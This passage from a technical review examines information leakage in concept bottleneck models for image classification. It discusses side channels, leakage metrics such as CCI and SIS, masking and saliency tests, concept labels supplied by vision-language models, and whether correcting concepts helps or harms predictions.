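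The clearest test uses small pictures of clothing and eight concepts that cannot distinguish all ten classes. A head given the true concepts reaches only 60% accuracy.

| Model | Label accuracy | Concept accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Head on true concepts | 60.0% | – |
| Ordinary CBM | 91.2% | 96.7% |
| Ordinary CBM with side channel | 91.0% | 96.1% |
| CREAM without side channel | 57.1% | 99.1% |
| CREAM with side channel | 92.4% | 99.1% |

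In the CREAM rows, the concepts stay accurate and the side channel supplies the information they lack, as intended. The ordinary CBM was already leaking heavily, since it beat the true concepts by 31 points. Its concept and task accuracy both fell slightly when a side channel was added, so a side channel does not by itself remove leaked information from the concepts. The researchers say that a side channel consistently improves both kinds of accuracy, but it did not do so here, where the concepts were incomplete and the improvement should have been largest.

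Dropout can even push information back into them. Return to the task with one missing concept, and suppose that the side channel supplies the missing information whenever it is on. The label loss then pushes on the concept predictions only in the steps where the side channel is off. If that happens with probability $p$, the average push is $p$ times what it would be without a side channel. In the earlier calculation, leakage could begin once the head's weight $w$ exceeded 2λ. The condition now becomes

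$$w > \frac{2\lambda}{p}.$$

At λ = 1, the weight has to exceed 20 if $p = 0.1$, but only 2.5 if $p = 0.8$, the rate the researchers recommend as a default. Heavier dropout makes the head less dependent on the side channel and increases the training pressure on soft, jointly trained concepts to leak.

Their experiments measure this only when there is no side channel at all. In one clothing model, the graph restricted the links between concepts, but every concept could influence every class. It reached 90.3% accuracy, 30 points more than the true concepts allow, so the missing information had entered the concept predictions. When the graph also restricted the links from concepts to classes, accuracy was about 57% and this surplus disappeared, so most of the missing information did not reach the label. Comparable leakage measurements at intermediate dropout rates would show how much information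 returns to the concepts in normal use.

Some information stays in the side channel even at very high dropout rates. On the clothing images, CREAM kept the accuracy of an unrestricted network even with $p$ close to 1, because the few training steps with the side channel on were enough to train that channel. Dropout during training does not stop the model from using the side channel afterwards.

To measure how much the concepts matter, the researchers use Concept Channel Importance (CCI):

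$$\text{CCI} = \frac{\phi_c}{\phi_c + \phi_z}.$$

Here $\phi_c$ is the concepts' contribution to predicting the label and $\phi_z$ is the side channel's. Each is the average of the gain from using that source alone and the gain from adding it to the other. In the example with 95% and 98%, the contributions are 0.39 and 0.54 bits, which gives a CCI of 0.42. The researchers recommend keeping CCI above 0.5. In this simple case the threshold is exactly right, because CCI exceeds 0.5 whenever the concept matches the label more often than the side channel does.

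CCI rose with the dropout rate, and corrections improved accuracy more in models with a higher CCI. On the bird data with $p = 0.8$, CCI stayed above 0.5 even with only about 10% of the concepts. With $p = 0.1$, it fell below 0.5 once about 40% of them were removed. However, CCI counts all the information in the concept predictions, including leaked information, so it also rises if dropout pushes label information back into the concepts. A high CCI with very few concepts could mean that those concepts are highly informative, or that they leak.

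### Penalising dependence on the concepts

A side channel may also duplicate information that the concepts already contain. Correcting a concept then leaves a contradictory copy in the side channel. In *Benchmarking and Enhancing Disentanglement in Concept-Residual Models*, Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues (2023) tried to prevent this by reducing the dependence between the side channel and the concepts. They compared whitening, a penalty on correlations and a penalty on mutual information.

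Correct interventions worked better in models with less duplication, but they also improved accuracy in models with a lot of it. Zabounidis and colleagues conclude that good results under correct interventions do not show that the side channel is free of concept information. They therefore also disrupted the side channel's output. If the concept set is complete, the model should not need the side channel, so disrupting it should hardly change the model's accuracy.

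These penalties target only information that the side channel shares with the concepts. The side channel can keep information missing from the concepts, so a model can satisfy the penalty and still base its predictions mainly on the side channel. Conversely, the example with 95% and 98% shows that a side channel can be related to the concepts without duplicating them, because both predict the label.

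It is harder to tell whether the duplicated information returns to the concepts. If the penalties had moved much label information into the concepts, correct interventions would have removed it and should have become less useful. They became more useful, which is indirect evidence against much of it having returned. Comparing the leakage scores CTL and ICL with and without the penalty would test this directly.

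Independence can also make corrections harmful. Suppose that, for the birds whose wings and tails are either both black or both not black in 90% of cases, "black wing" is a named concept and tail colour is missing. The side channel could encode whether the tail matches the wing. The chance of a match is 90% whatever the wing colour, so this information is independent of wing colour, but combined with the wing concept it determines exactly whether the tail is black.

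Suppose the encoder mistakes a pale wing for a black one on a bird with a pale tail. If the side channel compares the tail with the predicted wing, it signals a mismatch, and the head correctly predicts a pale tail. When a person corrects the wing to pale, the side channel still signals a mismatch, so the head now wrongly predicts a black tail.

*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) argues that the side channel should be neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them. Its model gives the concept scores and the side channel's scores one joint normal distribution, including the covariance between them. When a person corrects a concept, the model updates the side channel to its most plausible values given the correction. If the two were independent, the correction would leave the side channel unchanged. The model therefore keeps some of the dependence that the other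 penalties try to remove.

Debot and Marra make a related objection using the Concept Memory Reasoner, whose side channel picks a logic rule to apply to the concepts. If the concepts contain everything relevant to the label, an independent side channel has no useful information for choosing a rule. It would have to choose more or less at random, and accuracy would fall sharply.

### Penalising reliance on the side channel

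Debot and Marra instead measure how often the side channel changes the answer. They compare two predictions for each image. The default prediction $y_x$ uses the side channel normally. For the other prediction, $\bar{y}_x$, they replace the side channel's output with a distribution $p(z)$ that is the same for every image, so only the concepts can distinguish one image from another. The Sidechannel Independence Score (SIS) is the share of images on which the predictions agree:

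$$\text{SIS} = \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\mathbf{1}\{y_x = \bar{y}_x\}\right].$$

A score of 1 means that removing the side channel never changes the predicted label. With 1,000 test images, the researchers' statistical bound places the true score within about 4.3 percentage points of the estimate, at 95% confidence.

They argue that SIS would detect a head that ignores the concepts completely, which the completeness score of Havasi and colleagues can miss. Completeness can be 1 for such a head if the side channel only repeats information from the concepts. SIS would detect the problem because the head could not distinguish the images once the side channel was removed.

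But SIS can also be high when the concepts do not determine the answer. In the example with 95% and 98%, the default prediction always follows the side channel, and the other prediction always follows the concept. The two predictions agree on 93.2% of images, so SIS is 93.2%, even though changing the concept never changes the default prediction. A high SIS shows that the concepts alone would usually have given the same answer, but not that the model used them.

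To use the idea as a regulariser, Debot and Marra add a penalty on the difference between the two predictions. In the notation used for joint training, the loss is

$$L_y + \lambda L_c + \beta\, D\big(p(y \mid \hat{c}, z),\, p(\bar{y} \mid \hat{c})\big),$$

where $D$ measures how far apart two distributions are and β sets the strength of the penalty. They also let the model learn $p(z)$ during training, which is cheaper than averaging over all the images.

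They tested five kinds of model on two datasets. On the celebrity photographs, the concepts were not sufficient to predict the labels, which included "young" and "attractive". The other task was to add two handwritten digits, and the concepts were the digits, so they fully determined the sum. Without the penalty, the most accurate models had low SIS on both datasets, which means they relied on the side channel even in the addition task, where the concepts were sufficient.

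On the celebrity data, stronger penalties raised SIS but lowered accuracy, sometimes only slightly. The most accurate model with a linear head scored 84.94% without the penalty and 84.75% with it. For "young", the penalty moved weight from unnamed side-channel values to concepts such as grey hair. For the concept residual model on the same data, dropout raised SIS only as far as was possible without losing accuracy, and another method that encourages concept use barely raised it. The published curves show only the best trade-offs from a grid of settings, so an arbitrary setting may do worse.

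On the addition task, models with a neural network head could reach high accuracy without relying on the side channel. Models with a linear head were either accurate and almost completely dependent on the side channel, or independent of it and very inaccurate. In the XOR task, for example, the side channel can supply "only the first is present" and "only the second is present", which a linear head only has to add. A side channel therefore compensates for a misspecified head as well as for missing concepts, and penalising it removes both kinds of help.

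In these experiments, Debot and Marra rounded every concept to 0 or 1 and prevented the label loss from adjusting the concept predictions, so the information that the penalty removed from the predictions could not easily return to the concepts. The loss of accuracy on the celebrity data is what one would expect if that information no longer reached the label. Because of this design, the results do not show how much information would have returned through soft concepts.

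They add that the penalty also works with joint training, but there it could encourage leakage. In the biopsy example, signs of metastasis in the side channel make the two predictions differ, which the penalty discourages. The same signs hidden in the number for tumour grade are available to both predictions, so the penalty does not discourage them. A jointly trained soft model could therefore reach high accuracy and a perfect SIS by moving the information from the side channel into the concept.

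## When concepts stop meaning what their names say

Leakage scores and SIS measure how much information reaches the label by each route, not whether the prediction for "black tail" depends on the bird's tail. An encoder can predict tail colour correctly from the chest, or learn from annotations that never matched the name, without adding any information beyond the true concept. Several studies have therefore tested what concept predictions depend on, and some of the failures they found are not leakage.

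### The right part of the image

Margeloiu and colleagues used saliency maps, which estimate how strongly each pixel influences a model's output. They examined bird photographs for which both a joint and an independent model had predicted the concept correctly. The maps for "wing pattern" highlighted the whole bird. For "leg colour", none of the three saliency methods highlighted the legs.

The independent model's encoder was not trained on the label loss, so pressure to store label information cannot explain its maps. A simpler explanation is that the majority-vote labels let an encoder succeed by recognising the species and outputting its usual leg colour. Such a prediction is right for the wrong reason, but it leaks only if its exact value also varies between species with the same leg colour.

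These maps are examples, not a systematic measurement, and Margeloiu and colleagues suspect that existing saliency methods may not suit CBMs. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Concept Bottleneck Models Through End-to-End Explanation* (2023), Furby, Cunnington and colleagues found a similar pattern on the same dataset. In one photograph of a sparrow, the maps for brown upperparts, a striped breast and a short bill were similar, although these concepts describe different parts of the body. A user who saw only one map might wrongly conclude that the model had used the right features. The same group warns in *Can we Constrain Concept Bottleneck Models to Learn Semantically Meaningful Input Features?* (2024) that such results may not apply to datasets in which each image has its own concept labels.

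Margeloiu and colleagues also compared how much each concept influenced the predicted species. They used a head trained on true concepts as the reference, and measured agreement with $R^2$, which is 1 for a perfect match. Agreement was 0.47 for the sequential model and 0.24 for the joint one. They conclude that the joint model does not use its concepts as intended. However, the 112 bird attributes contain more than enough information to identify the species, so two heads could weight them differently without either misusing them.

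Changing the image gives more direct evidence than a saliency map. In *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Respect Localities?*, Raman and colleagues define a concept's local region as a minimal set of pixels that determines its true value. A faithful prediction should not change when only pixels outside that region change. Their artificial images contain a triangle or a square at each of several locations, and the concepts indicate which shape is at each location. The shapes are independent of one another, so using pixels outside a concept's local region cannot improve a model's prediction of that concept.

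In one test, an optimiser searched for the changes outside the local region that altered each prediction most. The models had perfect concept and task accuracy, yet these changes shifted their predictions by at least 0.4 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. For seven-layer models, the average shift exceeded 0.9. Raman and colleagues call this measure "locality leakage", but it concerns robustness rather than extra information in the predictions. The search can also produce images unlike any the model would normally receive.

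In a milder test, they blacked out either the concept's own region or an unrelated concept's region. The table gives the average change in the prediction. It includes probabilistic CBMs and, for the shapes, the result of the optimiser's search.

| Dataset | Model | Own region masked | Unrelated region masked | Optimiser's search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial shapes | CBM | 0.500 | 0.052 | 1.000 |
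| Artificial shapes | CEM | 0.380 | 0.355 | 0.724 |
| Artificial shapes | Probabilistic CBM | 0.384 | 0.329 | 0.635 |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | CBM | 0.144 | 0.095 | – |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | CEM | 0.024 | 0.020 | – |
| COCO (everyday scenes) | Probabilistic CBM | 0.024 | 0.008 | – |
| CUB (birds) | CBM | 0.113 | 0.107 | – |
| CUB (birds) | CEM | 0.035 | 0.034 | – |
| CUB (birds) | Probabilistic CBM | 0.008 | 0.007 | – |

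When the researchers masked parts of the shapes images, the ordinary CBM's predictions depended mostly on the right region, although the optimiser could still change them completely. Raman and colleagues recommend CEMs and probabilistic CBMs, partly because the optimiser changed these models' predictions less. The masking results on the shapes do not support that recommendation, because both models responded almost as strongly to masking the wrong region as to masking the right one.

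In the bird images, masking the relevant part had hardly more effect than masking an unrelated one. A model could often predict the tail's colour with the tail blacked out, presumably from the head or body. The difference between masking relevant and unrelated parts was larger for the ordinary CBM on COCO, where the concepts are the objects in each scene. This fits the idea that species-level labels lead encoders to use other parts of the image, but the datasets also differ in their concepts and in the shape of the masks.

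Regularisation did little to solve the problem. On images with two shapes, neither weight decay nor adversarial training, which trains a model on deliberately altered inputs, reduced the effect of the optimiser's search below 0.6 without lowering accuracy. Adversarial training increased the effect in encoders with few layers. Adding a side channel did not help either, and the search still changed predictions by nearly 1 in encoders with five or seven layers.

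A concept can pass a location test and still leak. The exact value for "black wing" could depend only on the wing but encode the fine pattern of its feathers, and so reveal the species.

### Concepts that stand in for one another

A prediction that relies on the wrong part is often correct because concepts are correlated. In the earlier example, half of all birds have black wings, half have black tails, and 90% have both or neither. An encoder that predicts wing colour perfectly and copies that prediction for the tail is therefore 90% accurate on tails. Its two predictions share one bit of information, whereas the true concepts share 0.53 bits, so interconcept leakage is 0.47. If wings and tails always matched, the same encoder would have perfect accuracy and no leakage, still without using the tail. A stronger correlation can therefore make a stand-in harder to detect.

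Raman and colleagues state a theorem about such stand-ins. Suppose that a model knows several concepts perfectly, and that $s$ of their possible values each predict an unknown concept with an error of at most α. If each of these values occurs in at least a share β of images, the theorem allows a predictor that uses only the known concepts to reach an error of at most

$$\alpha + (1 - \beta)^s.$$

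With α = 0.05, β = 0.5 and five such values, the bound is about 8%. But the proof multiplies probabilities as if the known concepts were independent, which the theorem does not require. Suppose ten known concepts are copies of each other, each present in half of the images. The unknown concept is always present when they are, and has a 50% chance of being present when they are not. The bound is then about 0.1%, but no predictor using those ten concepts can have an error below 25%. The general point still holds, because a single known concept is enough to predict the unknown one if the two always match.

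More varied training data should help an encoder distinguish such concepts. Raman and colleagues trained models on between 25% and 100% of the combinations of concepts in each dataset. They measured the largest difference between predictions of the same concept on images where its true value was the same. This difference shrank as the number of combinations grew. With half the combinations, it was 0.06 on images with eight shapes, and 0.14 on both the birds and the everyday scenes.

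The experiment does not isolate the effect of variety, since removing combinations also removes training images. The measure also does not keep the local region fixed. Two black wings can look different in two photographs, and a prediction that responds to this difference may still depend only on the wing.

Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023) study the problem in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, which Raman and colleagues cite as evidence that correlations between concepts affect leakage. Interventions may not expose the problem. In *Understanding Inter-Concept Relationships in Concept-Based Models* (2024), Raman, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik varied the correlation between concepts and found that interventions worked better when it was stronger. In a dataset of coloured digits, for example, correcting the colour can also help a model identify the digit. This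 is a legitimate use of correlation, but a useful correction is therefore not evidence that the head treats each concept separately.

### A code that separately trained models share

If the extra information in concept predictions were an accident of training, two models would probably encode it differently. The AI Alignment Forum post *universality and hidden information in concept bottleneck* tests this with the bird photographs. Its models learned 109 attributes from each image's own annotations rather than from the majority vote for its species. They all started from the same network, already trained to classify ordinary photographs, but the layers that predicted concepts and species were trained from scratch.

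The author first compared the three training regimes. A full intervention replaced every predicted concept with labels averaged over the training set.

| Training | Species accuracy before intervention | Species accuracy after full intervention |
|---|---|---|
| Joint | about 70% | about 15% |
| Sequential | about 40% | about 30% |
| Independent | near 0% | 40–50% |

Joint training added about 30 points before intervention, but the joint model did much worse than the sequential one when given the true concepts, as one would expect from leakage. The sequential model also lost accuracy, perhaps partly because averaged labels differ from the predictions its head was trained on. The independent model's head had overfitted to the true concepts in the training data and could hardly use predicted ones.

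The author then passed the concept predictions of one joint model to the head of another. The second head performed nearly as well on these as on its own encoder's predictions, so the two models had encoded much of the extra information in the same way. Their encodings matched less well as the difference between the models' concept weights grew.

A sequentially trained head also did better with concept predictions from joint models, which it had never trained on, than with those from its own encoder. The joint encoders had apparently changed which concepts they predicted in ways that this head could already use. Freezing the head therefore does not prevent leakage if training can still change the encoder, which also matters for designs with a fixed head, such as SupCBM.

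Inserting averaged labels reduced the joint model's accuracy to about 15%. This drop would be surprising if the joint encoder were correcting noisy annotations, for instance by reporting a species' typical attributes when an annotator overlooked them. Such corrections would explain why different models agree, since they would have learned the same facts about birds, but inserting averaged labels should then have been fairly harmless.

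The shared starting network probably explains much of the agreement. Models trained from scratch did not share a code, but they were also much less accurate, so the comparison is weak. Even the pretrained models did not have identical codes. A small classifier could identify, with 82% to 98% accuracy, which of two models had produced a set of concept predictions.

The extra information varied by attribute, and the joint models' predictions differed most from the sequential model's for attributes with low entropy, such as those that very few birds have. This tendency was stronger at higher concept weights, although it varied unexpectedly between models. If the pattern holds, raising the concept weight may concentrate some of the remaining leakage in concepts whose accuracy looks excellent because they are almost always absent.

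Adding 50% dropout to the layer just before the concept predictions worked better than expected, consistently improving accuracy after full intervention. This dropout affects the encoder's features, so the result does not contradict the earlier argument that dropout on the concepts themselves could encourage a model to repeat label information across them.

### Labels that a machine supplied

In all these cases, people had annotated the concepts. When a vision-language model annotates them instead, the labels may not match the concept names even before training begins. *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, by Debole and colleagues, compares such labels with existing annotations on three datasets. On Shapes3D, LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, had an average precision of 13%, meaning that only 13% of the concepts it reported were present.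 Its average recall, the share of present concepts that it found, was also 13%. Average precision and recall were 69% and 67% on the celebrity photographs, and 92% and 66% on the birds.

The Shapes3D concepts are simple, such as "red wall" and "cube shaped object". The researchers suspect that the vision-language models' training data included these words but few artificial images of this kind.

They then trained models on the labels from each source, using the same concept list throughout. Each cell below gives the F1 of the label predictions (1 is perfect), the concept score and the leakage score. The leakage score is the one used earlier to compare VLG-CBM with an ordinary CBM, averaged over sets that start with the least relevant concepts.

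| Source of concept labels | Shapes3D | CelebA (celebrities) | CUB (birds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing annotations | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.18 | 0.95 / 0.75 / 0.41 | 0.69 / 0.91 / 0.10 |
| CLIP similarity (LF-CBM) | 0.96 / 0.31 / 0.64 | 0.99 / 0.41 / 0.53 | 0.68 / 0.25 / 0.01 |
| LLaVA's answers | 0.54 / 0.17 / 0.14 | 0.95 / 0.51 / 0.99 | 0.66 / 0.43 / 0.02 |

On Shapes3D, the task was to recognise a red pill-shaped object. LF-CBM did this almost as well as the ordinary CBM, although its concepts matched their names far less closely. Its concepts were leaking as well as inaccurate, because they predicted the label better than the true concepts did. The model trained on LLaVA's answers also had inaccurate concepts, but they did little to help it predict the label, so there wasn't much leakage.

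The low leakage scores on the birds are weaker evidence against leakage than they seem, because the true attributes already predict the labels so well that learned concepts can hardly improve on them. The researchers also warn that if a model predicts labels poorly, it will tend to get a low leakage score.

The concept scores need caution too. Debole and colleagues describe them as areas under the ROC curve, for which random guessing gives 0.5. A score of 0.17 would then mean that a model usually ranked images without the concept above images with it. The values would make more sense as areas under a precision–recall curve, where random guessing scores about the same as the concept's frequency. For the 42 concepts in Shapes3D, that would be 0.12 on average. This interpretation is a guess, but the large differences between rows matter more here than the absolute values.

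Across 75 trained models, concept scores correlated at −0.76 with the Oracle Impurity Score (OIS), whereas leakage was not correlated with it. This agrees with the earlier point that OIS counts ordinary mistakes as impurity.

Machine-made labels also change what a leakage score measures. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau and colleagues asked a language model to propose 195 concepts for classifying news articles. They then used two pretrained models to label each article by how similar its text and image were to each concept's name. CTL and ICL treat these similarities as the true concepts. If the similarity to "athletic performance" happened to be higher for food articles than for technology articles, reproducing this difference would not count as leakage under either score.

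The concept "athletic performance" also showed leakage. Early in training, its predictions clearly separated articles about food, music and technology, although the concept should have little to do with any of them. Later, the three distributions had nearly merged. By then the model had become better at predicting concepts and its penalty on CTL had taken effect, so the change cannot be attributed to the penalty alone.

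Moreau and colleagues tested the penalty and, separately, a more flexible head that learns a curve for each concept. Average CTL fell from 0.279 to 0.075 with the penalty, and from 0.208 to 0.145 with the flexible head. Each figure appears to average over models with and without the other change, which could hide an interaction. The complete model, with both changes, has a CTL of 0.005 in the main comparison. If the tests included this model, the averages imply that, without the penalty, CTL was about 0.27 for a linear head and 0.29 for a flexible one. The flexible head would then have reduced leakage only when combined with the penalty.

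Because the penalty targets CTL directly, interventions are a more independent check on leakage. On the news articles, the complete model became steadily more accurate as the researchers replaced predicted concept values with annotated ones. CT-CBM, a model that trains with a side channel and then discards it, became less accurate. Its CTL was 0.377, so the side channel had not kept label information out of the concepts. An independent model improved at first, then levelled off and declined slightly.

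The penalised model did not always do better. On 15 species of birds, with the larger of two pretrained networks, its CTL was 0.045, compared with 0.025 for the independent model. The bird test is unusually easy in one respect, because the researchers generated a text description of each bird from its annotated attributes and gave it to the model as input. With the smaller network, all four of the independent model's results are the same on the news articles as on DBpedia, a text dataset, which may be a copying error.

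### Unfamiliar inputs

Espinosa Zarlenga (2026) argues that leaked information may be useful on familiar images but become misleading when the images change. Espinosa Zarlenga, Dominici and colleagues (*Avoiding Leakage Poisoning*, 2025) tested this by adding random black and white pixels to photographs. Before any correction, a CEM with a quarter of the bird concepts had an accuracy of 24.1% when 5% of the pixels were noise, compared with 74.4% on clean images.

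Some of this loss comes from ordinary concept errors, which a person can correct. Correcting every concept separates these errors from leakage. An ordinary soft CBM then has the same accuracy on clean and noisy images. A CEM's corrected vectors still depend on the image, and its accuracy on noisy images stayed well below its accuracy on clean ones. Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues call this effect leakage poisoning.

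The ordinary CBM avoids the problem after full correction but cannot make up for missing concepts. On clean images with the same reduced concept set, it reached only 56.5%. The researchers therefore designed MixCEM, which limits the extra information when the model is unsure. Each of a concept's two vectors combines a fixed part, which is the same for every image, with a part computed from the image:

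$$c_i^{\pm} = \bar{c}_i^{\pm} + \left(1 - H(\hat{p}_i)\right) r_i^{\pm}(x).$$

Here $\bar{c}_i^{\pm}$ is the fixed part, $r_i^{\pm}(x)$ is the image-specific part and $H(\hat{p}_i)$ is the entropy of the predicted concept. The model keeps about 92% of the image-specific part at a probability of 0.99, 53% at 0.9 and none at 0.5. Training also randomly removes image-specific parts and adds a loss for predicting the label from only the fixed parts and the true concepts.

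MixCEM matched the CEM's 74.5% accuracy on clean bird images with the reduced concept set, and reached 29.7% with 5% noise. Its advantage was larger after interventions. On noisy animal photographs with a tenth of the concepts, it was up to about 48% more accurate than a CEM. It usually did at least as well as a classifier that used only the true values of the corrected concepts, but not on CIFAR-10 or for part of the range on the celebrity photographs.

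The design relies on the model being less certain about unfamiliar images, as it was with the noisy bird images. If a model were confidently wrong about a new kind of image, the formula would let most of the image-specific part through.

MixCEM also shows that a successful intervention can reveal little about the encoder. It still responded well to corrections when the researchers set the concept weight to zero, as long as they kept the loss on the fixed parts. That loss trains the head to predict the label from the true concepts, but does not train the model to predict those concepts from an image.

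### When a name is most reliable

The best results come from data in which concepts vary independently and the annotations describe what is visible in each image. The artificial shapes data met both conditions, and masking the right region affected the ordinary CBM's predictions about ten times as much as masking the wrong one. Training the encoder without the label loss removes another source of hidden information, but the independent model's saliency maps for leg colour show that this does not guarantee that a model uses the right part of the image.

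A concept's name is a less reliable guide to its meaning when the labels describe a whole class rather than each image, when concepts nearly always occur together, or when an automatic similarity score replaces a person's judgement. Joint training adds the risk that concepts carry hidden information about the task label, particularly when the concept loss has a low weight. In a CEM, the image-specific information can be harmful on unfamiliar inputs, even after every concept has been corrected.

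Much of this evidence comes from one dataset, CUB, including the saliency maps, the shared codes and several of the clearest results on masking and noise. The usual CUB labels allow only one combination of concepts per species, whereas the concepts in the artificial shapes are completely independent. Medical images probably lie in between, since clinical findings are often correlated but can vary between patients with the same diagnosis. The masking tests did not include x-rays, so they cannot show whether a prediction of bone spurs depends on the part of the image where the spurs appear.

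## The case that some leakage is harmless

A model that leaks can still be accurate, and people can often correct it. In a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, Espinosa Zarlenga concludes that researchers should control leakage instead of trying to eliminate it. He does not claim that leakage is always harmless, and he accepts that models can learn shortcuts or fail on unfamiliar inputs, but he treats shortcuts as a problem of neural networks in general.

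Espinosa Zarlenga considers incomplete concept sets normal outside benchmarks. Asking a language model for more concepts does not fully solve the problem, because the resulting models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks. If the label depends on something that no concept records, a developer must either accept lower accuracy or let the missing information reach the head by another route. Espinosa Zarlenga prefers the second option and cites user studies in which people valued accuracy above interpretability.

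### Two meanings of "interpretable"

The dispute is partly about what an interpretable model should let people do. One aim is steering, where a user corrects a concept to improve the predicted label. Another is reconstruction, where a user works out from the concepts why the model predicted its label.

Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable if its output can be traced uniquely to the values of meaningful concepts. In their biopsy example, the clinician cannot trace the recommendation this way because it depends on hidden signs of metastasis. For the same reason, the clinician cannot safely steer it by correcting the tumour grade.

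Espinosa Zarlenga replies that no one can test whether leakage reduces interpretability, because researchers haven't agreed on a measurable definition of it. He therefore relies on measures the field already uses: concept accuracy, the response to interventions and the head's weights. Most of his evidence concerns steering.

### Conditions for benign leakage

Espinosa Zarlenga divides each concept's representation into a part $\bar{c}_i$ that an intervention changes and a remainder $r_i$ that it leaves alone. He calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions, where $r$ stands for all the remainders together and $-i$ for every concept except $i$:

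- Sufficiency: $I(y; r \mid c) \approx I(y; x \mid c)$. The remainders contain all the information about the label that the image provides and the true concepts lack.
- Localisation: $I(y; \bar{c}_i \mid r_i, \hat{c}_{-i}) \approx I(y; c_i \mid c_{-i})$. Whatever a concept contributes to predicting the label is in the part that an intervention changes.

The biopsy model fails this test if it stores signs of metastasis in the number for tumour grade, because correcting the grade overwrites them. It could pass if it stored them in a side channel, since the clinician could then correct the grade without overwriting them.

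This definition counts information in a side channel as leakage, but scores such as CTL and ICL, which Parisini and colleagues apply to the named concepts, would not. Some of the disagreement is therefore about what "leakage" means. Parisini and colleagues also list side channels as a possible response to incomplete concepts, as long as the model does not rely on them too heavily.

### The intervention loss

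To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a third term to the joint loss:

$$L_y + \lambda L_c + \lambda_{\text{int}} L_{\text{int}}, \qquad L_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\left[L_y\big(f(g(x \mid c)), y\big)\right].$$

Here $g(x \mid c)$ is what the head receives after someone has set every concept to its true value. The intervention loss $L_{\text{int}}$ is the label loss on that input, so computing it only requires running the head a second time. This added about 10% to the training time for a CEM.

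If the head is flexible enough and interventions leave the remainders intact, the lowest value that the intervention loss can reach is

$$H(y \mid c, r) = H(y \mid c) - I(y; r \mid c).$$

The data determine $H(y \mid c)$, so training can lower the loss only by putting more of the missing information into $r$. In the earlier task with one of three concepts missing, the other two leave 0.5 bits of uncertainty about the label, so the loss can fall from 0.5 bits to 0 if the remainders supply the missing information. Unlike the other regularisers, this one rewards leakage, but only leakage that an intervention does not overwrite.

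The proof covers sufficiency but assumes that interventions are already localised. Espinosa Zarlenga suggests that they become localised because neural networks tend to learn simple solutions. When training supplies a concept's true value, it is simpler for the head to use that value than for the encoder to store the same information elsewhere.

He tested this idea on an ordinary network with no concept loss. He assigned 22 of its internal units to bird concepts and replaced their values with the true concept values when calculating the intervention loss. Corrections then improved the network's species predictions, and the units learned to predict their concepts with an average AUC of 0.81, compared with 0.94 for an independently trained CBM. This supports the hypothesis, although the annotations still influenced training through the intervention loss. The result also shows that a model can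 respond well to corrections even when its own concept predictions are mediocre.

An ordinary soft CBM has no remainder, because correcting every concept overwrites the head's entire input. The intervention loss here only trains the head on true concepts, much as independent training does. This loss cannot supply missing information after a full correction, and the usual label loss can still push hidden information into the concept predictions.

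### Steering with incomplete bird concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga's main experiments used 22 of the 112 bird attributes. CEMs trained with random interventions and CBMs with a small side channel responded well to corrections. Other leaking models, including joint logit models, CEMs trained without random interventions and CBMs with 500 side-channel values, did not improve as more concepts were corrected. With all 112 attributes, every model improved under correction, so leakage alone did not cause the failures.

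Leakage does not necessarily prevent steering, since adding the intervention loss made all three of those designs respond to corrections. The CBM with 500 side-channel values identified 73.3% of species before any correction, compared with 47.6% for an independently trained CBM. Their concept predictions were about equally good, with AUCs of 0.937 and 0.939. After several corrections, the side-channel model was also more accurate than the independent model was after a full correction.

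The 26-point gap in accuracy is larger than what a model must give up to avoid leakage. When Parisini and colleagues trained a flexible head on the true values of 22 bird attributes, apparently the same reduced set, it reached 83.6% accuracy. The attributes therefore allow higher accuracy than the leaking model achieved before correction. Much of the independent model's shortfall probably came from errors in its concept predictions and from its linear head, which was trained only on true values.

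*Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* compares a model that has a side channel and a version of the intervention loss with stronger baselines that do not leak, including hard models that represent correlations between concepts. Its tests also use 22 bird attributes. The researchers report that their model was more accurate on incomplete concept sets and still responded well to corrections. This supports Espinosa Zarlenga's claim that side information can improve accuracy without making corrections useless.

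He found similar results on four other tasks, including one on everyday objects with 143 machine-generated concepts and one on animals with only nine of the 85 concepts. On a dataset with 717 types of scene and about 20 images of each, he also switched off 75% of the side-channel values at random during training to stop the models from memorising images.

On the animal task, with the intervention loss, joint soft CBMs were more accurate than independent ones before correction, but their accuracy fell when corrections began because each correction replaced a number that had contained useful hidden information. Someone who corrected only a few concepts could therefore have made the model less accurate.

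### When a person corrects only some concepts

Users will rarely check every concept, especially when there are hundreds, so Verghese and colleagues study what happens before all the concepts have been corrected. The group includes people from both sides of the dispute, among them Espinosa Zarlenga and Parisini's co-author Christopher Banerji.

They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts $S$ as

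$$\eta(S) = R_S - R_\varnothing,$$

where $R_S$ is the average label loss after the correction and $R_\varnothing$ is the average loss before it. A positive value means that accurate corrections made the predictions worse. Endpoint harm is the value after correcting every concept, and partial harm is the value after correcting only some.

Correcting some concepts can make a model's output worse even when correcting all of them does not. Suppose a head uses the difference between two concept predictions, and a dark photograph makes both predictions 0.3 too high. The errors cancel, so the difference is right. Correcting only one prediction makes the difference wrong by 0.3, and correcting both makes it right again. The intervention loss measures only the result of correcting every concept, so it would not detect this error.

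Verghese and colleagues also prove that interventions can cause harm even when a model satisfies localisation exactly and sufficiency almost exactly. Their construction carries over to the biopsy example. Suppose the right dose of a drug is one unit if the tumour grade is high, plus ten units if the cancer has spread. If "high" and "has spread" are each coded as 1, and their opposites as 0, the side channel stores only whether the predicted grade and the spread differ.

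For a patient with a low grade whose cancer has spread, the right dose is 10 units. Suppose the encoder wrongly predicts a high grade. The side channel then indicates "no difference", so the head correctly infers that the cancer has spread and recommends 11 units. When a clinician corrects the grade to low, the side channel still indicates "no difference", so the head now infers that the cancer has not spread and recommends 0 units.

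Suppose the encoder gets the grade wrong in 1% of cases, and high grade and spread are independent and each occur half the time. Correcting the grade then raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 1. Localisation holds exactly, and the side channel falls short of sufficiency by only 0.08 bits out of 1.

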